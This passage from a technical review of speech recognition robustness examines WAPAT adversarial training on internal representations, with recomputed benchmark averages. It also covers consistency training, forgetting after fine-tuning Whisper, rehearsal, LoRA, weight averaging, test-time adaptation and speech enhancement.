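Before pre-training, a separate program called a tokenizer converts the recordings and sentences into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. The Speech Transformer then learns to predict the phonemes in hidden parts of each recording. Pre-training also replaces some of the Speech Transformer's output vectors with the vectors for the matching phonemes, so the Shared Transformer learns to accept either. As a result, the output of the sixth layer roughly represents the phoneme spoken in each 20-millisecond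 step.

Qi and colleagues call the part that produces this representation a "phoneme-unit tokenizer". The name is confusing because Zhang and colleagues' tokenizer outputs discrete labels, and one cannot add a small number to a label. Qi and colleagues most plausibly perturb the output of the sixth layer, since they call the same part the speech transformer elsewhere.

A representation close to phonemes does not guarantee good results on new domains. On SUPERB, a benchmark for pre-trained speech models, this version of SpeechLM had a WER of 4.98% on the standard recognition task, compared with 6.42% for HuBERT, but it did worse on the out-of-domain task, with 49.04% against 46.69%.

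### WAPAT step by step

Let T be the frozen lower layers, x the recording, y its transcript and θ the weights that training can change. The simpler version of the method, phoneme adversarial training, solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_CTC( T(x) + δ, y, θ ) ]

This is the usual objective of adversarial training, except that δ is added to T(x) instead of x. The full method uses an altered copy of the recording to choose δ:

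1. Pass the recording through the frozen layers to get z = T(x), and move z to a random point at most ε away.
2. Apply one of five augmentations, A, to a copy of the recording and pass it through the same layers to get z′ = T(A(x)).
3. Compute the gradients of the CTC loss at z and z′. These gradients, η and η′, serve as provisional perturbations.
4. Compute the final perturbation, δ = ∇_z [ L_CTC(z, y, θ) − D_KL( p(z + η) ‖ p(z′ + η′) ) ].
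5. Add δ to z and cut the result back to the allowed range, which gives ẑ = Π_ε(z + δ).
6. Update the weights to lower L_CTC(ẑ, y, θ).

The full objective is therefore

min over θ of the average of L_CTC( ẑ, y, θ )

where ẑ comes from steps 1 to 5. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the two outputs are identical. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for one input and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other, the divergence is 0.09. The minus sign in step 4 makes the search favour directions that raise the loss while keeping the two outputs similar. Qi and colleagues argue that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary, where a slight variation can make them harmless, and that the divergence term selects more stable ones.

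The divergence affects only the choice of perturbation. In step 6 the model trains on the CTC loss alone, so nothing directly rewards it for giving the same output for both copies, and it never trains on the altered copy itself.

The five augmentations change the pitch, add recorded noise at an SNR of 0 to 40 dB, remove a narrow frequency band, silence random stretches and simulate room echo. Qi and colleagues give the pitch range as ±300 semitones but presumably mean hundredths of a semitone, since 300 semitones is 25 octaves.

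### The published results

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned SpeechLM on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on LibriSpeech, the seven other ESB datasets and CHiME-4. They compared WAPAT with four alternatives. SpecAugment masks parts of the spectrogram, and WavAugment applies WAPAT's five augmentations in the ordinary way. DEMUCS removes noise before recognition. AdvEx is the single-step adversarial training from *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. Qi and colleagues describe AdvEx as perturbing the waveform, although the original study perturbed acoustic features.

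The last two rows of the table are recomputed from the individual results. All values are WER in percent.

| Test set | SpecAugment | WavAugment | AdvEx | DEMUCS | WAPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, cleaner | 3.32 | 3.34 | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 7.34 | 7.35 | 7.36 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| CHiME-4 | 45.49 | 35.65 | 46.10 | 33.57 | 32.68 |
| Common Voice | 38.46 | 38.16 | 38.35 | 43.63 | 36.43 |
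| VoxPopuli | 36.47 | 36.64 | 36.74 | 36.71 | 36.38 |
| TED-LIUM | 19.03 | 18.12 | 18.18 | 18.31 | 18.12 |
| GigaSpeech | 24.57 | 25.53 | 24.49 | 24.39 | 24.25 |
| SPGISpeech | 20.10 | 18.99 | 19.36 | 26.24 | 18.40 |
| Earnings-22 | 51.10 | 52.79 | 52.01 | 56.76 | 49.78 |
| AMI | 45.02 | 46.10 | 44.79 | 44.63 | 44.53 |
| Published average, without LibriSpeech | 36.19 | 34.18 | 36.24 | 35.32 | 32.58 |
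| Recomputed average | 35.03 | 34.00 | 35.00 | 35.53 | 32.57 |
| Recomputed, also without CHiME-4 | 33.54 | 33.76 | 33.42 | 35.81 | 32.56 |

WAPAT has the lowest WER on every test set, counting two ties. This consistency is the best evidence that the method helps, because it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But WAPAT's lead over the next best method is at most 0.14 points on VoxPopuli, GigaSpeech and AMI, and exceeds one point only on Common Voice and Earnings-22.

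Qi and colleagues call their average an ESB score, but it is not comparable with other ESB scores because it leaves out LibriSpeech and includes CHiME-4, while ESB's rule is to do the opposite.

### Recomputing the averages

WAPAT's published average is within 0.01 points of the average of the results in its column, but the other four published averages don't match their columns. The largest discrepancy is for AdvEx, whose results average 35.00%, not the published 36.24%. Qi and colleagues report that WAPAT has a relative improvement of 10% over AdvEx, but the recomputed averages give 6.9%.

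CHiME-4 accounts for about 70% of the remaining 2.4-point gap between WAPAT and AdvEx. WAPAT trains with recorded noise and AdvEx does not, which should help WAPAT on these noisy recordings. The other two methods that deal with noise directly, WavAugment and DEMUCS, also do much better than AdvEx on CHiME-4. WAPAT's lead there is therefore only weak evidence for perturbing a representation instead of the input. Without CHiME-4, WAPAT leads AdvEx by 0.86 points.

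Qi and colleagues do not publish the individual results behind the 36.47% figure for training without adversarial examples, so it cannot be checked. If it is too high by about as much as the averages for SpecAugment and AdvEx are, WAPAT's gain shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2.7. The abstract gives a WER reduction of 6.28%, which matches neither the absolute drop from 36.47% to 32.58% (3.89 points) nor the relative drop (10.7%).

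Even the largest of these gains is small compared with the effect of more varied training data. In the tests described earlier, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 9.0% on Common Voice and 4.0% on TED talks, while WAPAT had 36.43% and 18.12%. The text normalisation may differ, but not by enough to explain gaps this large.

### Which part of the method helps?

Qi and colleagues also tested the parts of WAPAT separately and varied the perturbation size.

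| Training | LibriSpeech, cleaner | LibriSpeech, harder | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 3.34% | 7.38% | 36.47% |
| Phoneme adversarial training, no altered copy | 3.32% | 7.34% | 35.18% |
| WAPAT, ε = 0.005 | 3.32% | 7.35% | 34.42% |
| WAPAT, ε = 0.01 | 3.32% | 7.28% | 32.58% |
| WAPAT, ε = 0.015 | 3.32% | 7.31% | 33.24% |

By these figures, perturbing the representation gives a third of the gain and the altered copy gives the rest. Ordinary WavAugment, at 34.00% after recomputation, also does better than phoneme adversarial training alone. So the augmentations seem to matter more than the adversarial part, although the combination, WAPAT, is 1.4 points better than WavAugment. WAPAT also appears more reliable. When Qi and colleagues tried each augmentation separately, every one helped with WAPAT, but some made ordinary training worse on particular datasets,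 such as time masking on TED-LIUM.

A perturbation size of 0.01 gave the best average, but Qi and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose it. If they picked the best of three settings using the test sets, the reported gain is slightly too high. They also report only one run per setting, so part of a one-point difference could come from the random order of the training data.

The WAPAT evaluation also lacks a comparison with random perturbations. Any small noise in the sixth layer might make the model more robust, even if it doesn't follow the gradient. The original AdvEx study included this control for a version of its method in which a second model, trained on clean speech, guides the training. The average WER on Aurora-4 was 9.70% without perturbations, 9.48% with random ones and 8.50% with adversarial ones of the same size. The direction of the perturbations clearly mattered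 in that experiment, and the same control for WAPAT would show whether it also matters in the sixth layer.

### The result on clean speech

LibriSpeech's cleaner test set has about 52,600 words, so the improvement from 3.34% to 3.32% amounts to about ten fewer word errors. That is far too few to show that WAPAT improves clean recognition, but the result does suggest that any loss is small, at least on audiobooks.

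But AdvEx did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy either. Its WER of 3.36% amounts to about ten more word errors than the baseline. All the methods are within 0.04 points of each other, so the experiment shows no clear loss of clean accuracy for WAPAT to avoid. In the original AdvEx study, however, clean WER rose by 0.3 points. Qi and colleagues may have seen no such rise because they fine-tuned an already accurate model with small perturbations.

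To show that the internal perturbation avoids the trade-off, an experiment would have to make both methods strong enough that the ordinary one loses clean accuracy. The two methods' strengths cannot be compared here. WAPAT's limit of 0.01 applies to internal vectors, and Qi and colleagues do not give the typical size of those vectors, so the limit cannot be converted into an SNR.

Qi and colleagues did not attack the finished model, so their results also don't show whether it is secure. An attacker changes the waveform, and the frozen lower layers are not trained to resist such changes. A faint perturbation could move their output much further than 0.01, outside the range that the upper layers have learned to handle. The researchers did not test loudness either, so the results cover only natural noise and domain shift.

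### Consistency between two altered copies

WAPAT uses the similarity of two outputs only to design an attack. Consistency training is simpler because it trains the model itself to give similar outputs for two altered copies of a recording. In one language system, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a consistency loss and FreeLB adversarial training scored the same, and the developers kept the consistency loss because it needed less computation.

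For speech, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-CTC*, mask two copies of the same spectrogram independently and pass both through one CTC model. The training loss is

L = ½ [ L_CTC(a, y) + L_CTC(b, y) ] + 0.2 · L_CR

L_CR = ½ Σ_t [ D_KL( sg(b_t) ‖ a_t ) + D_KL( sg(a_t) ‖ b_t ) ]

Here a_t and b_t are the label probabilities for the two copies at step t. The operation sg treats its argument as a fixed target, so each output moves towards the other. Where one copy is masked, the model has to predict the missing sounds from context, using the output for the other copy as its target.

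The table gives WER on LibriSpeech for a model with 64 million parameters. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes the two outputs differ even if the copies are identical.

| Training | Cleaner test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CTC | 2.51% | 6.02% |
| Ordinary CTC with more masking | 2.68% | 6.28% |
| Consistency, identical copies | 2.27% | 5.11% |
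| Consistency, different copies | 2.19% | 4.98% |
| Consistency, different copies, more masking | 2.12% | 4.62% |

The full method makes about 200 fewer errors than ordinary CTC on the cleaner test set, a larger reduction than WAPAT's ten. More computation does not explain this, because Yao and colleagues halved the batch size and the number of epochs to compensate for processing two copies. More masking raised WER in ordinary training but lowered it in consistency training, so an augmentation's effect on clean accuracy can depend on the loss used with it.

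More than 60% of the improvement appears even when the copies are identical, so the method seems to work largely by reducing overfitting and only partly by making the model insensitive to changes in the sound. Yao and colleagues found that it makes the model less overconfident, lowering the average probability of its chosen non-blank labels from 98.5% to 89.4%. A separate penalty that only smooths the outputs achieved about half of the full gain, lowering WER to 2.32% and 5.22%.

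These results show that consistency training can improve clean accuracy, but they do not confirm WAPAT's claim about new domains. In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues tested each model on the corpus it was trained on. On GigaSpeech, WER fell from 11.27% to 10.72% for a model of the same size, but the training data cover the same mixture of sources as the test data. Testing the LibriSpeech models on the other ESB datasets would test this directly. *BranchShine-CR* (2026), a multilingual system that transcribes speech into phonetic symbols, uses nearly the same loss and gradually increases the weight of the consistency term over the first 2,000 updates.

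### Matching disturbed speech to clean speech

Another approach trains a student model to match, from a noisy recording, what a teacher model produces from the clean version, so the target is fixed in advance. This requires both versions of every recording, but developers can make the noisy one by adding noise to the clean one.

The AdvEx study combined adversarial examples with teacher-student training on Aurora-4. Teacher-student training alone lowered WER from 3.21% to 2.86% on clean speech and from 18.11% to 15.80% on speech with noise and microphone distortion. Adding adversarial examples lowered WER on the distorted speech further, to 13.09%, but raised clean WER to 3.08%. The combination is still better than the original model on both kinds of speech, and it makes only about a dozen more word errors on clean speech than teacher-student training alone.

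The student's WER depends heavily on what it is trained to match in the teacher. *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) compares several losses for Whisper. Without a teacher, WER was 12.77% on clean speech and 42.77% at an SNR of −10 dB. Matching the teacher's output probabilities raised these to 14.61% and 46.48%. Matching only the final layer's representation lowered clean WER to 12.37% and left noisy WER about the same, at 42.97%. The three other losses made both worse, and one tripled clean WER.

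Nafez and colleagues provide the clearest test of adding a representation penalty to adversarial training. They trained TransferBreaker with and without its penalty on the encoder, for three models in three languages. On average, the penalty lowered WER under attack from 31.4% to 28.4%, while clean WER stayed at 19.6%. Clean WER fell by 0.8 points in all three languages for Whisper medium and rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points for wav2vec 2.0. The penalty therefore adds robustness with almost no further loss of clean accuracy, but it does not remove the loss caused by adversarial training. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training data.

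Small accuracy gains on noisy audio can also depend on which noise the testers use. *EchoDistill* (2026) trains audio language models, which answer questions about recordings, to respond to noisy audio as they do to clean audio. In a repeat of its test at −10 dB with newly generated noise, accuracy on speech tasks was 57.75%, compared with 57.25% for a standard training method. The new method corrected 31 of the standard method's wrong answers but got 29 wrong that the standard method had answered correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −3.75 to 4.75 points.

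## What does adapting a recogniser to a new domain cost on the old one?

Fine-tuning a recogniser on speech from one domain often raises its WER elsewhere, because the training loss covers only the new speech. In a 2026 study, fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on European Portuguese nearly halved its WER in that language but increased its errors in English by about a quarter. Much of this degradation is avoidable. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies kept about three quarters of the improvement without making English recognition worse. Developers can also adapt the model temporarily to each recording, or remove noise before recognition, but noise removal now tends to make strong recognisers less accurate.

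### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

Let L_old be the loss on the old kind of speech. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δw, the old loss changes by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ ∇L_old · Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the old loss curves. After its original training, a model is close to a minimum of L_old, so the gradient ∇L_old is near zero and the second term dominates. That term is positive around a minimum and grows with the square of the distance, so moving the weights twice as far does about four times the damage. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

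The gradient is not zero for speech that the original training covered poorly, so fine-tuning can lower the loss on speech that resembles the new data, even speech from another collection.

### Whisper before and after fine-tuning

Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned all the weights of Whisper large-v3 on about 350 hours of European Portuguese from ten corpora. Whisper's training data is unreleased, so other test sets have to stand in for it. The multilingual test set comes from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. Its score is an average across languages, using word error rate for some and character error rate for others.

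| Test data | Original Whisper | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| European Portuguese, the ten training corpora | 15.62% | 8.54% |
| European Portuguese, five other corpora | 25.21% | 17.65% |
| African and Asian Portuguese | 29.00% | 23.96% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 22.17% | 27.00% |
| English, Open ASR Leaderboard | 7.17% | 8.83% |
| 21 languages, FLEURS | 12.06% | 16.25% |

The fine-tuned model improved on unfamiliar European Portuguese and on African and Asian varieties, which Carvalho and colleagues think are closer to the training speech. It got worse on Brazilian Portuguese.

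Training on a small amount of new data can cause a similar loss of accuracy on the old domain. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) cites an experiment by Qian and colleagues in which training Whisper large-v3 on twelve hours of Irish raised its LibriSpeech WER from 3.7% to 8.8%.

### How a developer can miss the loss

Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo on 997 hours of Turkish and came first on a public Turkish leaderboard. WER on its media speech fell from 12.17% to 9.02%. Another team at his university then tested the model on 100 FLEURS recordings in 20 conditions, with and without noise and audio compression. On the clean versions, the fine-tuned model's WER was 9.18%, compared with 6.55% for the original Whisper. Averaged over all 20 conditions, the figures were 13.49% and 10.92%.

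Gündüz trained the model further on speech with added noise and echo, but its WER in the noise conditions was still higher than the original model's (11.91% compared with 9.12%). The retrained model had adapted to a particular mixture of Turkish recordings, and the test differed from those in more than noise.

In Gündüz's own test on 120 clips from a source that also supplied training data, a later fine-tuned model had an error rate of 7.52%, compared with 8.00% for the original. But on the other team's recordings, the original was better by 1.3 points. Gündüz recommends testing on at least one collection that someone else produced independently of the training data. A larger sample from the same source would miss the same problems, as he found with a set of 4,181 clips.

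### Mixing in old data

Rehearsal, also called experience replay, adds old recordings to the training batches. The loss becomes

L = L_new + μ · L_old

where μ sets the weight of the old recordings. An update that would damage old behaviour now raises part of the loss, so training has a reason to avoid it.

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, measured the effect in an encoder-decoder model that learned US English, Dutch, Swedish, Polish and Russian in that order. The languages shared an encoder but had separate decoders.

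| Training | US English, learned first | Russian, learned last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.4% | 11.0% |
| Rehearsal with 500 stored recordings | 36.8% | 12.4% |
| Rehearsal with 2,000 stored recordings | 31.0% | 12.0% |

WER on US English was 17.3% before the model learned the other languages, so the larger memory prevented about two thirds of the forgetting but raised WER on Russian by one point. The earlier languages shared the memory equally, so during the Russian stage it held only about 500 of the roughly 350,000 US recordings.

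Rehearsal also works alongside a penalty for changing the weights that matter for old speech. In *Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025), a study of clinical telephone speech, the penalty alone gave a WER of 34.55% on the calls but raised WER on Kathbath, a corpus of Indian languages, by 4.76 points. Adding rehearsal reduced that rise to 2.55 points and left WER on the calls almost unchanged, at 34.66%.

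Developers who fine-tune Whisper cannot replay its original training data, so they have to choose a substitute, which may not represent the abilities the model could lose. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) describes fine-tuning Whisper on both typical speech and dysarthric speech, which a motor disorder makes harder to understand. Recognition of dysarthric speech improved greatly. But on one of the two corpora, recognition of typical speech became substantially worse, even though the training data included typical speech.

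Recognisers built on a large language model can also learn new vocabulary from text. In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026), using transcribed audio to adapt such a recogniser to banking calls raised its errors on the original domains. Training on text alone, or on batches that mixed text with some audio, improved recognition of the banking calls and did less harm to recognition on the original domains.

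### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · A B

A has r columns and B has r rows, and α sets the scale. For a 1,280 by 1,280 weight matrix and r = 32, LoRA trains 81,920 numbers instead of about 1.6 million.

Software can keep the correction separate and switch it off for speech from the old domain, which restores the original model exactly. To do this, the application needs to know which domain each recording comes from. Many developers instead merge the correction into the original weights W₀, and the old behaviour is then no longer guaranteed. A low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them.

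Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation*, show how much adaptation can damage performance on the old domain. They adapted Whisper large-v3-turbo to speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, then tested it on ordinary speech in six languages. They also tested a version that penalises large values in A and B. For a value with mean m and a fixed spread, the penalty grows as m²/(2 × 0.01²), so it is a hundred times larger for a mean of 0.1 than for a mean of 0.01. The table gives error rates in percent. The original model's error on the six languages was 11.06%.

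| New speech | New, original model | New, LoRA | New, penalised LoRA | Old, LoRA | Old, penalised LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAME (Mandarin and English) | 29.40 | 17.75 | 21.19 | 62.80 | 11.19 |
| ArzEn (Egyptian Arabic and English) | 52.80 | 34.65 | 38.22 | 33.78 | 20.42 |
| Fisher (Spanish and English) | 29.40 | 19.92 | 20.73 | 23.31 | 10.54 |

The identical starting figures for SEAME and Fisher may be a copying error. On SEAME, the penalty removed nearly all the forgetting and kept about 70% of the gain, but substantial forgetting remained on ArzEn. These are extreme cases partly because training used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate in Gündüz's later LoRA runs.

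### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also fine-tune normally and then move part of the way back. If w₀ are the original weights and w₁ the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has

w = (1 − a) w₀ + a w₁

The averaged weights (1 − a)w₀ + aw₁ give the original model at a = 0 and the fine-tuned one at a = 1. If each loss is quadratic along the line between them, with the old-domain loss lowest at w₀ and the new-domain loss lowest at w₁, the averaged model has a² of the fine-tuned model's forgetting and misses (1 − a)² of its gain. At a = 0.5, it has a quarter of the forgetting and three quarters of the gain.

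Vander Eeckt and Van hamme averaged the shared encoder after each new language, with a weight a of either 0.5 every time or 1/t for the t-th language, which falls from 1/2 for Dutch to 1/5 for Russian. The table's results for a = 0 come from their experiment with an encoder frozen after training on US English.

| a | US English | Russian | Mean of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3% | 21.2% | 25.1% |
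| 1/t | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 11.0% | 34.7% |

As a rises, WER on US English increases slowly at first and then steeply, while most of the improvement on Russian comes early. At a = 0.5, the model has 26% of the full forgetting and 85% of the gain. The result is close to the quadratic estimate partly by luck, because four rounds of averaging had reduced the share of the original weights to a sixteenth.

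The compromise is smaller when the domains are similar. When the same researchers trained a model on six English dialects in turn, plain fine-tuning raised WER on US English from 17.3% to 19.4%. Averaging with a = 1/t kept it at 17.2% and gave a WER of 10.4% on Irish English, the last dialect, compared with 11.4% for plain fine-tuning.

The method is easy to tune because trying another value of a requires no training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which applied it to image classifiers, recommends a = 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about the new domain. However, one of the two models being averaged must still have the old ability. When Gündüz averaged two of his narrowed Turkish models, one trained from the other, the result was no better than the better of the two.

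Carvalho and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper on each of the ten Portuguese corpora and averaged the copies, a procedure that *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts* (2023) had proposed earlier. They also tested TSV-M, which keeps the strongest directions of each copy's change in weights, reduces the overlap between these directions and adds the result to the original weights. Their own variant, BoostedTSV-M, strengthens the weaker directions.

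| Model | European Portuguese, training corpora | English | 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 15.62% | 7.17% | 12.06% |
| One model fine-tuned on everything | 8.54% | 8.83% | 16.25% |
| Average of the ten copies | 10.15% | 7.14% | 11.84% |
| Average of the ten copies and the original | 11.25% | 7.14% | 11.68% |
| TSV-M | 9.41% | 7.24% | 13.46% |
| BoostedTSV-M | 9.27% | 7.60% | 14.43% |

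The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of averaging. Carvalho and colleagues trained the single model for ten epochs, but trained the ten copies for only three, at a fifth of the learning rate. The single model, trained on all the data, might also have forgotten less with fewer epochs and a lower learning rate.

### Is the loss a necessary price?

These results suggest that the loss depends mostly on how developers adapt the model. The plain average of ten copies achieved 77% of joint fine-tuning's gain in European Portuguese, with no loss in English or, on average, across the 21 languages. Another method, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that conflicts with old languages. In one test with Whisper large-v3, *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.04% and a WER of 12.91% on the new languages.

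The last part of the gain seems harder to get without losing accuracy on the old domain. BoostedTSV-M reached 90% of the gain from joint fine-tuning, but its error on the 21 languages was 2.4 points above the original model's. This may be a limit of the merging methods. In the experiment by Likhomanenko and colleagues, training on five corpora together from the start gave the best result on all of them, so one network can handle several domains if it is trained on all of them.

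The effect of adaptation on other domains also depends on the model. Gündüz adapted Whisper and MMS, Meta's multilingual CTC model, to the same 12.5 hours of Kazakh and tested them on five other kinds of Kazakh speech. Overall, WER rose by 2.23 points for Whisper and fell by 3.46 for MMS, and two more training runs of each gave similar results. Whisper's WER fell by 10 points on parliamentary speeches, which resemble the read-aloud speech used for training, but rose by 6.7 on podcasts.

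Gündüz suspects Whisper's decoder, which can overfit to the wording of the training transcripts, but the two models also differ in size, training data and room for improvement. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) points to the encoder instead. After adaptation to Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu, English WER was 31.26% when only the encoder was updated and 18.27% when only the decoder was. The encoder-only version lost more accuracy in English but learned Lelepa better, with a character error rate of 29.87% against 34.68%.

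Broader training data can also help. In a second attempt at Turkish, Gündüz started from the larger Whisper large-v3, used a more varied 875-hour mixture and averaged three checkpoints. WER fell from 20.28% to 17.01% on YouTube speech and stayed level on FLEURS, at 8.16% compared with 8.26%. He changed several things at once and used other FLEURS recordings to decide when to stop training, so the result does not show which change helped or how well the model would do on a new source.

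### Adapting to each recording

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use, without transcripts. Lin, Li and Lee (2022), in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, introduced a version for single recordings called SUTA. It relies on entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is between labels:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33. SUTA takes a CTC model through four steps:

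1. Transcribe the recording and divide the output scores by a temperature of 2.5, which flattens the probabilities so that confident frames still influence the update.
2. Compute the average entropy, leaving out frames where the blank is most likely, and a second loss that is high when different labels compete in the same frames.
3. Update the feature extractor and the normalisation layers to lower a weighted sum of the two, 0.3 of the entropy and 0.7 of the other loss.
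4. Repeat ten times, output the transcript and restore the original weights.

SUTA resets the model after each recording, so nothing the model learns from one recording can worsen its transcription of the next. Lin and colleagues tested SUTA on a small wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech.

| Test set | Without adaptation | With SUTA |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, harder | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| LibriSpeech, harder, with strong white noise | 24.4% | 16.7% |
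| CHiME-3 (noisy read speech) | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| Common Voice | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| TED talks | 13.2% | 11.9% |

WER fell even on LibriSpeech without added noise. The researchers chose their settings on the noisy version of the same recordings, so both LibriSpeech results may be slightly optimistic. For the cleaner test set, they report only the WER before adaptation, 3.4%, so it is unclear whether SUTA harms recognition of speech that the model already transcribes almost perfectly.

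Lowering entropy makes the model more certain of its preferred label, whether or not that label is right. Lin and colleagues also tried training the model on its own transcript of each recording. This helped slightly when they updated only the normalisation layers, but WER rose sharply when they updated more of the model.

*SUTA-LM* (2025) found that the best number of updates varies between recordings, so any fixed number is too many for some. Running a fixed number of updates and then letting a language model choose among the candidate transcripts gave inconsistent results. Choosing the number separately for each recording gave a lower average WER than SUTA alone (21.3%) or the language model alone (22.4%), and took less than half as long as combining a fixed number of updates with the language model.

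Other researchers let the changes accumulate, as in *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech* (2024). This suits noise that persists from one recording to the next, but without the reset, the model can gradually lose its original abilities. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists methods designed to prevent this loss. It also notes that most speech methods are hard to use with large models because computing gradients back through the feature encoder takes a lot of memory. *ZO-ASR* (2025) adapts a model without these gradients, using no more memory than ordinary recognition.

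### Removing noise before recognition

A denoiser, or speech enhancer, changes the recogniser's input but not its weights. It can smear the spectrum or introduce sudden breaks, and few recognisers have been trained on speech with such artefacts.

De Oliveira and colleagues ran five enhancers on 30 noisy recordings, with SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. The table gives WER, capped at 100% per recording, for two of the enhancers. NCSN++M estimates the clean speech directly, while SGMSE+ generates it with a diffusion model.

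| Listener or recogniser | Clean original | Noisy | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Whisper base | 2.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 22.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| Human listeners | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% |

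The enhancer NCSN++M helped the older CTC models, QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0. Every version of Whisper and Parakeet, like the human listeners, did better on the original noisy recordings than on the output of any of the five enhancers. Whisper and Parakeet were trained on large amounts of noisy speech, so they already handle the noise, and only the artefacts added by enhancement are new to them. The enhancers were all trained on the same dataset, which was not the test dataset, and an enhancer trained on noise like that in the test might do less harm.

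Other recent studies also found that processing audio to clean it up can make recognition worse. In *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), enhancing medical speech raised Gemini's error from 11% to 58% at one level of white noise, measured by a version of WER that accounts for meaning. Enhancement did less harm with other noises. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper transcribed Bengali and English speech less accurately after SAM-Audio, a sound-separation model, had processed it.

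De Oliveira and colleagues did not run the enhancers on the clean recordings. Nafez and colleagues did so in their defence experiments, where CleanUNet raised Whisper medium's clean WER by 1.5 points. An enhancer can add artefacts to a recording even when there is no noise to remove.

Observation addition reduces the artefacts by mixing some of the original recording back in. *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (2025) gives the formula as

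ỹ = ω x + (1 − ω) ŷ

where x is the noisy recording, ŷ the enhanced one and ω a number between 0 and 1. With ω = 1, the recogniser receives the original recording. In this basic form the developer fixes ω in advance, so a value low enough to help a weak recogniser in loud noise will also pass most of the enhancer's artefacts on when the speech is clean.
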